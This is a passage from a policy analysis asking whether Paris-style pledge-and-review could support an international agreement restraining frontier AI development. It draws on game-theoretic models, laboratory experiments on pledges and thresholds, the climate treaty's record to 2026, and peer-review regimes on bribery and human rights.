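For AI, the small number of states that matter is a bigger problem than the choice of model. Harstad notes that if every relevant state would join under either procedure, the one that produces deeper commitments is better. In the two-state version of the example, both states join under full bargaining and contribute 2 units each. Pledge-and-review with the same weight of 2/9 gives about 1.2 each, and wider membership can't make up the difference because no other state has anything to restrain. With that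 weight, pledge-and-review produces more total restraint than full bargaining only when at least six states have something to restrain.

The model also assumes that other states might reject a pledge, a risk that is mostly absent under the Paris Agreement. A few governments blocked the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, so a state preparing its first pledge before Paris had some reason to fear objections. Since then, governments have filed their pledges without needing any other state's approval. A disappointed government can pledge less next time or leave, but those threats are weaker than a veto. For Harstad's mechanism to work in an AI treaty, pledges would need a real approval step, at least among the few states hosting frontier developers.

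In his model, as in the work of Downs and colleagues, smaller pledges leave less to gain from cheating, so states are more likely to keep them without enforcement. Pledge-and-review is therefore likely to produce high compliance whether or not it restrains anyone much.

### Could shallow pledges deepen?

The optimists reply that these models treat cooperation as a single bargain, or as the same bargain repeated, but early action can change the cost of later action. The political scientist Thomas Hale calls this "catalytic cooperation" in a 2020 article of that name. He argues that cutting emissions often brings local benefits, that some states and companies want to act regardless of others, and that their action makes it easier for the rest to follow. With solar power, for example, early buyers paid high prices, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, and governments with little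 interest in the climate then bought them too. On this view, a treaty should help those who are willing to act get started and bring in the others later.

Charles Sabel and David Victor make a related case for what they call experimentalism in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). Nobody knows at first how to cut emissions from, say, steel, so a detailed treaty would only write guesses into law. They propose that governments and firms agree on a broad goal, try different solutions, compare results and revise the rules as they learn. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, which Downs and colleagues treat as shallow. Both readings can be correct, because the protocol asked for little at first, but amendments from 1990 onwards turned partial cuts into a phase-out as industry found substitutes. In Sabel and Victor's account, firms looked for substitutes because they expected regulators to restrict the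 old chemicals whether or not the firms cooperated, rather than out of goodwill.

In the ten-state example, suppose a first round of modest restraint halves the cost of later restraint, to *q*²/4. Each state acting alone then raises its restraint from 1 to 2, without enforcement or bargaining. But the joint optimum also doubles, to 20, so self-set pledges still deliver a tenth of it. Lower costs close the gap only if they are low enough that states want to do all that is needed for their own reasons, as may happen with solar power.

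Some of these mechanisms plausibly exist for AI safety. A government that pays to develop a good test for dangerous capabilities can share it with others at a fraction of the original cost. The same goes for methods of securing model weights or checking how a data centre uses its chips. Companies have their own reasons to make their models reliable and prevent theft. A testing requirement in one country also creates auditors and officials who know how to test models and have an interest in spreading the practice. The UK's AI Security Institute and similar bodies elsewhere already employ some of the staff that an experimentalist scheme would need.

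If one state makes its developers forgo training runs for a year, the next state doesn't find it any easier to do the same, and may be more tempted to take the lead. Solar panels replaced coal because they supplied the same electricity, whereas a smaller or later model gives its developer less of what it wanted. Early action on safety could still make restraint easier indirectly, for instance by giving governments a reliable way to check that a rival has stopped, but someone has to develop that method first.

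Learning by trial also requires errors that people can notice and survive. A failed scheme for cleaner steel wastes money but can be improved on, whereas a weak rule on frontier models might appear to work for years before one severe failure. Experimentalism therefore seems better suited to testing, security and incident reporting than to deciding which systems nobody should build. It would also need something like the threat that made the chemical firms act. Exclusion from a large market such as the European Union's is the closest equivalent, but it would do little to restrain a model that a company or government uses only at home.

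### The evidence that would settle it

Telling deep compliance from shallow requires a credible estimate of what each state would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest roughly approximating this with either the situation when states signed or a projection of the trend before that. For AI, these two baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose a country's largest training run used 10^26 operations, and it pledges a ceiling of 10^27. The pledge requires no cut from the level at signing. But if the country's developers had been on course to pass 10^27 within two years, it requires considerable restraint, provided the ceiling stays in place.

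Better evidence would come from plans that developers made before negotiations began, when governments had no reason to exaggerate them. These include orders for chips, contracts for electricity, building permits for data centres, and internal schedules for training and release. Early plans would also help show whether a state changed its behaviour in order to sign, an effect that Simmons and Hopkins raise and that an estimate made on the day of signature would miss.

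The most convincing sign of depth would be a developer that had the chips, power and money for a larger training run but didn't start it, in a country whose pledge ruled it out. Investigators would still have to exclude ordinary explanations, such as a disappointing earlier model or too few customers. Much of the evidence would be in company files, so a treaty designed to allow this check would have to provide for collecting the plans at the start, before anyone knew which of them the pledges would affect.

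## Laboratory experiments on pledges, review and thresholds

Economists can test the effect of a rule by paying students to play the same game with and without it, a comparison that a real treaty does not allow. In a typical game, each player can keep some money or contribute it to a common goal, and everyone suffers a large loss if the group contributes too little.

### Grading other players

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested the Paris design directly with 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each player had 5 chips worth €0.10 each, 15 chips worth €1 each, and €19 that they could lose but not contribute. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the five players. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of the loss fell steadily, reaching zero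 only if the group contributed everything. Each player ended with €24 if everyone contributed all their chips and €14.50 if no one contributed any, but a player gained by keeping a €1 chip whatever the others did.

Each player first proposed a group target, and the median proposal was adopted. Players then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages, with everyone's first contribution shown before the second. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The whole group saw each player's average grade, which did not affect anyone's payoff.

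Grading most clearly affected targets. Players who did not grade one another proposed targets of 79 chips on average, while those who did so after the pledges or at the end proposed about 13 more. Pledges rose too, mainly because players pledged more when the target was higher. Contributions hardly changed when grading came after the pledges or midway. They were 19 per cent higher when grading came at the end, which cut the average probability of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. With ten groups in each version, however, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

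The effect shrank at each step from target to pledge to contribution. Multiplying the study's significant estimates together links 13 extra chips on the target to 2.7 more chips pledged by each player, and those to just under 2 more chips contributed, out of a possible 20. Even this may overstate the effect, because the experimenters assigned the grading but not the pledges, and people who already meant to give a lot probably pledged a lot.

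A low pledge almost always preceded a low contribution, but a high pledge could precede a high or a low one. Much depended on a few individuals. The eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips had one free rider in total (a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage). The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had ten free riders, and their more cooperative members cut back once they saw this. A later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, likewise found that communication helped groups as a whole but did not change how the genuine free riders behaved.

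### Known and unknown thresholds

Pledges are more useful when everyone knows where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 50 groups of ten played a similar game once. Each player had 10 cheap and 10 expensive chips, at the same prices as before, and lost €15 if the group's contribution fell short of a threshold. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, after the players had contributed.

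The theory behind the experiment predicts how wide the range can be before cooperation fails. An extra expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the player who gives it, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, the extra chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. Contributing therefore pays only if

15/*R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

Within that limit, each player does best to contribute as long as the others do, so the group only has to coordinate. Beyond it, each player does better by contributing less, even though all of them would prefer to be safe. Two of the ranges were more than 10 but no more than 30 chips wide, which put them just beyond the limit.

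| Threshold (chips) | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total contributed | Players who kept their pledge | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

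Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, where the theory predicted it would, though contributions never fell to the predicted zero. Pledges kept rising as contributions collapsed, so anyone who saw only the pledges would have thought the groups with the widest range were the most committed. In a questionnaire afterwards, players facing the wider ranges said they had chosen their pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

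The first and last rows come from an experiment that the same two economists published in 2012. In that experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, so players could disagree about how bad a disaster would be and still cooperate, provided they knew what would trigger it.

The same formula helps explain why grading achieved so little. In that experiment the threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 100 chips, a range of 50, and the loss was €20. With that loss, cooperation could sustain itself only if the range was about 21 chips or less. The players were therefore asking one another to act against their own interests, and a bad grade gave them little reason to do so.

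Uncertainty about the threshold does less harm when the game is repeated. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave each member of 40 six-person groups $40 and let them contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. With a known threshold of $120, the average probability of avoiding the loss was 90 per cent. When the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, it was 42 per cent, still well above the near-zero rate in the one-round game.

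In two other versions, players learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised contributions to the level of the groups that knew the threshold. The probability of avoiding the loss also rose, to 61 per cent, although this increase could be due to chance. Only two of these ten groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, even though it would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

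Pledges can work well even between rich and poor when the threshold is known. *Inequality, Communication and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) also used 40 groups of six, ten rounds and a target of 120, this time in euros. A group that missed the target had a 50 per cent chance of losing all its remaining money. In half the groups, a computer made three players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds, leaving them with €28 at the start of the fourth, while the other three paid nothing and still had €40. Some groups could then announce their intended contributions at two points in the game.

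Without announcements, five of the ten equal groups and two of the ten unequal groups reached the target. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups did. The increase from two to six suggests that announcements helped unequal groups, but ten groups are too few to be sure. Players largely kept their word: over the last three rounds, the unequal groups promised €32.60 on average and paid €31.80. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich caught up with the poor, and each ended up contributing about €20. In those that failed, the rich contributed €16 and the poor €21. A player in this game had little reason to break a promise that others were keeping, because missing a known target would waste everyone's earlier payments.

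### Changing how players make their pledges

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared Paris-style individual commitments with two alternatives. Participants played in groups of four whose members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from cooperation. Under complex common commitments, which resemble Kyoto, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate commitment for each player. Under a uniform common commitment, each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Players could refuse to take part in any of the negotiations.

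| Rule | Took part (enforced) | Investment, enforced | Promised, not enforced | Investment, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Complex common commitments | 88% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform common commitment | 82% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The promises and investments are percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group. The uniform rule did better because a player who raised the lowest proposal raised everyone else's contribution, and nobody could end up contributing more than the others had agreed to. With enforcement, players negotiating complex commitments reached agreement only 43 per cent of the time, but those who agreed promised nearly as much as players under the uniform rule. In a separate test with identical players, the two common rules produced almost the same investment, so the difficulty was dividing the effort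 among unequal players.

An AI treaty could use the uniform rule by setting one ceiling on training compute for all members. Under that rule, though, the most reluctant participant determines the outcome. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that this would wreck an agreement among 192 countries and suggest starting with a club of the main players. A club for frontier AI could not leave out the United States or China, and either could propose a ceiling too high to matter.

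Another change is to let players reject one another's pledges, as in Harstad's model. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) had pairs of students play 20 rounds, changing partners each time. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.75 to each player. In the ordinary game, players contributed 2.6 units on average. When pledges took effect only if both players approved them, and players otherwise kept their 12 units, the average rose to 5.5 and did not decline over time.

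Approval helped least when players learned only after pledging how much each would get from a rejection, which is the kind of uncertainty Harstad's model relies on. Contributions in that case averaged 3.3 units. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that approval lets people who will cooperate if others do the same make a generous offer without risking exploitation. The experiment's results are the most encouraging for an AI agreement between two governments, but the computer carried out every approved pledge, so neither player could approve a deal and then cheat.

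Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, removed that guarantee. Their 371 participants played in groups of three, and each chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds. Each unit earned 12 points unless a disaster wiped out the player's earnings for the round. The probability of disaster was the group's total production divided by 100, then squared. Purely selfish players would each produce about 26 units, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The best outcome for the group was about 19 units each, with a risk of one third.

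In some versions, players pledged a production limit every three rounds, put the set of pledges to a majority vote and then decided individually whether to join. Some versions added a fine of 8 points for each unit above the pledge. Others let players award each other reputation points, and the player with the most had a tree planted in their name. Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges were too weak, and pledges, fines and peer evaluation all failed to reduce production. This is the shallow cooperation that Downs and his co-authors described. Players could avoid every fine by pledging a high limit, so the fines enforced the pledges but did not make them stronger.

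Penalizing players for too little effort, whatever they pledged, would close that loophole. The penalty usually suggested is lost trade, but in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), linking trade to a public good sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how the gains from cooperating on trade compared with those from cooperating on the public good.

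### From the laboratory to frontier AI

The threshold experiments are the most relevant to AI. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds, whereas governments do not know how capable a model must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous and have not agreed on a range of candidates. If the pattern carries over, an AI treaty would attract ambitious pledges but much weaker action. Better science would help only if it located the threshold quite precisely, since narrowing the range to within 30 per cent of its midpoint had no effect in the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues.

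Players in all the pledge experiments could also see exactly what the others had contributed, whereas governments cannot see secret training runs. The closest match is the version of the grading game in which players graded one another before contributing. They could judge only pledges, and each extra chip pledged improved a player's grade by a third of a point. Players who graded at the end based their grades mainly on contributions, and if two players had given the same amount, the one who had pledged more got the worse grade. An AI review that could not check conduct would therefore tend to reward promises. Secrecy also weakens the motive to contribute. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a game in which groups of six students gave substantially more to a climate campaign when others could see their contributions than when they were anonymous.

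The games probably understate the temptation to defect in AI, because none of them lets a player use what they have kept against another player. When a student kept a chip, they gained €1 and the others lost only their share of the benefit from contributing it, whereas a government that kept training while its rival paused might gain a lasting military or commercial advantage.

In other respects the games are too pessimistic or leave out conditions that governments face. Anonymous students have no voters, newspapers or opposition parties, so the weak effect of grades is evidence about pressure from other players, but little evidence about the domestic pressure that Bodansky expects from review. The students also faced the loss within the same session, whereas a leader may be out of office by the time the damage arrives. But governments deal with one another for decades and can respond to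 a broken promise later.

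## The record of the Paris Agreement since 2015

In more than ten years under the Paris rules, governments have made two further rounds of pledges and completed one global stocktake, and the United States has withdrawn twice. Nearly every state joined, but most file their documents late, and global emissions are about as high as they have ever been. Projected warming has fallen a good deal since 2015, though it is harder to say how much of that fall the treaty caused.

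### Filing on time and filing late

The agreement's clearest improvement on Kyoto is its coverage. It had 195 parties, counting the European Union as one, until the United States left in January 2026, reducing the number to 194. Iran, Libya and Yemen signed but never ratified. By August 2026, 154 countries that produce 71 per cent of global emissions had filed new NDCs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*.

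Fewer parties submitted their NDCs on time in 2025 than in 2020. The earlier round was due by the end of 2020, during the pandemic, and the UN's climate secretariat counted 75 parties that met the deadline, 28 of them through a joint EU plan. By October 2021 the count had reached 143. The next round was due in February 2025, and only 13 parties filed in time. The secretariat's head, Simon Stiell, had told governments that they could reasonably take longer over a better plan, provided it arrived by September. PIK's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* reports that only 60 parties had submitted or announced one by 30 September. A draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), puts the total at 167 parties, or 86 per cent, 21 months after the deadline.

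The first biennial transparency reports were due at the end of 2024. According to the same draft, about 72 per cent of parties had submitted a total of 140 reports. It also lists 112 expert reviews and 80 parties that had faced questions from other governments. Some parties that did not report are not in breach, because the detailed rules let the least developed countries and small island states report at their own discretion.

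Most states eventually file their climate plans, which is a respectable record for a treaty that cannot punish those that don't. But late filing, which matters little for a ten-year emissions target, would matter more for AI. If governments filed annual AI pledges as slowly as they filed the 2025 climate plans, more than two thirds of the pledges would arrive with less than five months left to run.

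### What the pledges add up to

Two groups regularly estimate how much warming national pledges would lead to by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual gap report, which compares the pledges with what the temperature goal requires. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, makes its own projections. The newest UNEP figures below come from ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026), and the newest Climate Action Tracker figures come from its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The 2015 figures are the ones both groups published around the time of the Paris conference.

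| Scenario | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP: states keep their pledges | about 3.5°C | 2.6°C |
| UNEP: current policies continue | not compared here | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker: states keep their near-term pledges | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker: states also meet their long-term targets | no separate figure | 2.1°C |
| Climate Action Tracker: current policies continue | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |

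In 2015 UNEP and Climate Action Tracker estimated the warming implied by the same pledges, and their figures differed by 0.8°C. UNEP reported the level that warming had a two-in-three chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker reported its middle estimate, and each had to guess what states would do after 2030. Both have changed their methods since. UNEP's figure has fallen by 0.9°C and Climate Action Tracker's near-term figure by 0.1°C, so people can cite the first to argue that pledges have become much stronger and the second to dispute it.

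The smaller year-to-year changes are even less reliable. In 2025 UNEP lowered its warming projections by 0.3°C, but a third of that came from a change in method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP warned in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the American withdrawal would cancel about another 0.1°C of that reduction. In 2026 the outlook under the pledges got worse, partly because of the withdrawal and partly because UNEP had revised its estimates of past emissions.

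The pledges fall far short of the goal whichever baseline is used. Warming will now exceed 1.5°C, so UNEP measures the gap against a path that peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this path requires emissions 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035, while the current pledges, if fully met, would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent. The gap for 2035 is smaller than it was against the old path. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, warns that this is not progress, since the gap shrank only because years of delay forced UNEP to adopt an easier benchmark.

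The gap between pledges and policies is more informative for treaty design. UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming if states keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue with current policies, so keeping the pledges would reduce warming by only 0.2°C. Climate Action Tracker puts the difference at 0.1°C, and even that overstates the pledges' effect, because when a state's target allows more emissions than the state is expected to produce, the group uses the expected emissions in its total instead.

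Weak targets of this kind are common among the states that look most compliant, which fits the pattern Downs and his co-authors described. Many countries need stronger policies to meet their NDCs, and those on track typically have targets "much weaker than where current trends would put emissions", in Rogelj's words. India, for example, promised in its NDC that half of its electricity-generating capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, and its government announced in 2025 that it had met the target five years early. This could be a success of Indian energy policy, a sign that the target was too low, or quite possibly both.

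Global emissions have not begun to fall. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, within the margin of error of the 2024 figure. Growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. According to UNEP's executive summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion.

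### The first stocktake and the failure in Antalya

The global stocktake is supposed to prompt stronger pledges. The first one ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a decision calling on countries to transition away from fossil fuels and, by 2030, to triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of improvement in energy efficiency. It also called on governments to revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2024.

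By the autumn of 2025, only 13 countries had updated their 2030 targets, and together they produced less than 1 per cent of global emissions, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. Climate Action Tracker found that the new round of targets for 2035 left its projection of warming under near-term targets unchanged at 2.6°C, and it says progress has essentially stalled for five years. Rogelj reports that only a few of the sector goals set in Dubai are on track, all of them related to renewables.

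Governments could have responded to these results at the next conference, COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, but it became the longest COP ever held and the first since 2009 to end without an overall political agreement. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, joined by Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, while more than 130 parties refused to adopt a text without one. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out. They also say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance. The parties could not agree to repeat a phrase on fossil fuels that they had all approved in Dubai three years earlier.

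The conference did adopt decisions on adaptation, finance and other matters. In a less noticed failure, the parties postponed guidance on the features of NDCs to their next session. When states write their own pledges, they need common rules to make those pledges comparable. Because the climate talks work by consensus, a handful of governments can delay those rules.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries went ahead without the rest and signed a separate pledge that electricity would supply 35 per cent of final energy use by 2035. This resembles Hale's catalytic cooperation, but it happened outside the treaty's process for renewing pledges.

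### Losing the United States twice

The United States joined the agreement in September 2016 under President Obama. President Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but the treaty's waiting periods kept it in until 4 November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Obama's successors could leave and rejoin by letter because of the same flexibility that had let him join without a new Senate vote.

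The treaty survived the first American withdrawal without losing any other party, and almost all of the 167 new climate plans arrived after Trump had ordered the second. Under Paris, a government can keep its NDC whatever the United States does. A treaty with interdependent targets would have been more fragile, because the departure of a large emitter would have given every other state grounds to reopen its own target.

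The effect on the climate is harder to isolate. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP's figure of about 0.1°C uses the same group's data, so it offers little independent support. The UN secretariat now expects the new NDCs to cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, down from the 10 per cent it expected a year earlier. The American exit helps explain the drop, because the earlier estimate included the United States, but that estimate also relied on guesses for many missing plans.

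These effects come from removing a target from a calculation, and actual emissions may not change by the same amount. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. The United States was still a party throughout that year, as it was from 2017 to 2020, when the first Trump administration was dismantling the policies behind the country's pledge. American climate policy changed direction with each change of president, and formal membership followed months or years later. This suggests that membership did little to restrain a government that had rejected the treaty's aims.

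Other countries' pledges remained mostly useful after the United States withdrew, because it produces only about an eighth of global emissions. An AI treaty would lose a much larger share of the activity it was meant to govern if a country with several frontier developers left.

### Separating the treaty from everything else

Officials often overstate the agreement's effect by crediting it with the whole fall in projected warming. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, said that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C if states carry out their current pledges. But current policies lead to 2.8°C. And in 2015 Climate Action Tracker expected warming above 4°C only in a world with no climate policies, and 3.6°C with the policies that already existed. Crediting UN cooperation with the whole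 difference assumes that no government would have had a climate policy of its own, even those that wanted cleaner air or less dependence on imported fuel.

Technology is the other large influence. The price of solar power fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and much of that fall came before the Paris Agreement entered into force. German subsidies and Chinese factories contributed heavily to the fall. UNEP acknowledges that solar and wind have since outpaced the most optimistic forecasts. A forecaster who underestimated solar power in 2015 would have had to lower the warming projection later even if the agreement had failed.

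A common first step is to break emissions into factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy.

If the last factor falls, an economy is using cleaner energy. But a carbon tax and cheap solar panels both lower that factor, so researchers cannot use the formula to separate their effects. To measure a policy's effect, they need to estimate what the country would have emitted without it.

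Several studies have examined how domestic climate policy affects emissions. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. It estimates that each new climate law reduced emissions per unit of national income by 0.78 per cent over its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. Together, the laws kept emissions in 2016 about 5.9 billion tonnes lower than they would otherwise have been. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) is less encouraging. It searched for sudden drops in emissions across 41 countries and matched them with some 1,500 policies, but found only 63 cases of large reductions.

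So climate policy can work, as UNEP also says, but this evidence does not show that the treaty led to the policies. The savings Eskander and Fankhauser found for 2016 came almost entirely from laws older than the Paris Agreement, so governments could legislate without it. Their statistical method would also be hard to apply to the treaty. Researchers usually remove the effect of cheaper technology by comparing countries in the same year, since a fall in the world price of solar panels reaches all of them. But nearly all countries joined Paris at about the same time, so the comparison would remove most of the treaty's effect too.

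Kyoto's effect on emissions is easier to test than that of Paris because many countries had no targets under Kyoto. Economists could therefore use synthetic control, which combines several countries without targets into a composite whose emissions match those of a country with a target before the treaty. Any later difference between the two is an estimate of the treaty's effect. Almer and Winkler (2017) found little evidence that Kyoto had reduced emissions, while Maamoun (2019) estimated a reduction of about 7 per cent. Such estimates can vary considerably with the choice of countries for the composite and of the date when the treaty began to matter. For Paris, the only countries available for a composite would be Iran, Libya and Yemen, and the last two have had civil wars.

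Reviews of the wider literature are cautious. In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC concluded with high confidence that Kyoto had reduced emissions in some countries. It made a weaker claim about Paris, concluding with medium confidence that the agreement had led to new policies and targets and to greater transparency. Raiser and colleagues (2020) systematically mapped the published evidence in *Is the Paris Agreement effective?*, but most countries had not yet renewed a pledge, so the available studies mainly addressed whether the design ought to work.

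The broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), is also the least favourable to pledge-and-review. It combined 224 studies of treaties in many fields and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, which Paris lacks. The review gives reason to doubt pledge-and-review but does not settle the question, because it covers few treaties that resemble Paris and because states may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

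### Two readings of the same decade

Supporters can argue that the agreement has worked slowly. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker expected governments' pledges to limit warming to 2.7°C, while their policies pointed to 3.6°C. Their policies now point to 2.7°C, so governments as a group have roughly caught up with their first pledges. Cogswell argues that international cooperation made this progress possible.

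A sceptic can accept all of those figures and still argue that policies improved because clean energy became cheap, and that the pledges only reflected the improvement. By Climate Action Tracker's figures, near-term pledges have barely changed since 2015, although each NDC is supposed to go further than the last. If review and renewal were raising ambition, we would expect pledges to have stayed well ahead of policies as policies improved.

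Long-term targets are the supporters' best evidence. The agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of this century. Few governments had a net-zero target when they adopted it, but by the end of 2021 the European Union, China and India had all announced one. The treaty's wording very probably explains why so many governments adopted the same kind of goal in so few years, which cheaper solar panels don't explain. These targets account for the half-degree difference between Climate Action Tracker's projections of 2.6°C and 2.1°C. But they fall due decades after the leaders who announced them leave office, so they may predict action as poorly as the targets in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did.

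One way to choose between the readings is to look at cases where clean technology is not yet cheap, because progress there requires a government to give something up and is harder to attribute to falling prices. The results are mostly poor. Methane emissions rose by 3.5 per cent between 2020 and 2023, and countries are meeting only the Dubai goals for renewables. As an exception, deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 31 per cent in 2024, but this followed the election of a president who had campaigned on protecting the forest. The treaty may have strengthened his political position at home, as Bodansky would expect, but deforestation rose under his predecessor while the treaty was also in force.

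## Peer review and public shaming in other treaties

The Paris Agreement's record can't clearly show whether exposure changes what governments do. Governments also review one another on human rights, bribery, money laundering and nuclear safety. Some of these review systems allow better comparisons, because reviewers singled out only some countries or because only some bad reviews had consequences.

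| Regime | Who reviews | What the public sees | What can follow a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review of human rights | Other governments | The state's report, the session and its answer to each recommendation | More questions about five years later |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Officials from two member states, then the whole group | The full report | Extra visits, public statements, warnings about the country's companies |
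| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Trained assessors, then the members | The full report, with ratings, and lists of failing countries | Closer monitoring and more cautious banks |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other countries' nuclear regulators | Most national reports and a general summary, but not the debates | More questions three years later |
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016 | Nobody formally | Pledges and progress reports that states chose to publish | Embarrassment in front of other leaders |

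### Human rights and foreign bribery

The United Nations began the Universal Periodic Review in 2008. Each member state reports on its human rights record and then answers other governments' questions in a three-and-a-half-hour session. The state receives no grade, but any government may make recommendations, and the state chooses which ones to support. So many governments wanted to speak at China's review in January 2024 that each had 45 seconds, and China later accepted about 70 per cent of the recommendations. A high acceptance rate may not reflect cooperation, because a state can reach one by accepting vague recommendations from friendly governments and declining the specific ones.

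In a 2018 article on these recommendations, the political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments tend to be lenient with their allies and critical of their rivals, yet a state is more likely to accept a recommendation from an ally. The governments with the most influence over a state are therefore the least inclined to criticise it. A state can also skip its review, as the United States did in November 2025, and the other states have no way to penalise it.

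The OECD's Working Group on Bribery is stricter. It monitors a 1997 convention whose members must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Officials from two member countries visit the state under review, interview prosecutors, companies and journalists, and draft a report on how well the state enforces its law. The state can argue with the draft, but it cannot block the final version or keep it secret.

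The working group's best-known dispute was with the United Kingdom. In December 2006 British prosecutors dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, citing national security. The working group sent a team for an extra visit, and in 2008 it published a severe report warning that foreign business partners and development banks might start to check British companies more carefully. The Saudi investigation was not reopened, but Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010. Lawyers in Britain had been working on a new law for years, so the criticism from abroad helped people who already had a bill to promote, much as Bodansky expects climate reviews to do.

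In a 2018 article, Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky tested whether the reviews affected foreign companies investing in Vietnam. Firms rarely admit to bribery, so the survey gave each firm a list of activities and asked only how many it had engaged in. A random half of the firms had bribery on their list, and the difference between the two groups' average answers estimates how common bribery is. After the working group began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, bribery fell among firms from member countries compared with firms from elsewhere. This is unusually good evidence that peer review can change conduct, though it comes from one country and concerns reviews that cover enforcement as well as laws.

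The convention does less to constrain the two countries that matter most for AI. China has not joined it. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department later resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines. American opponents of AI restraint could make the same argument about Chinese competitors.

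### The grey list

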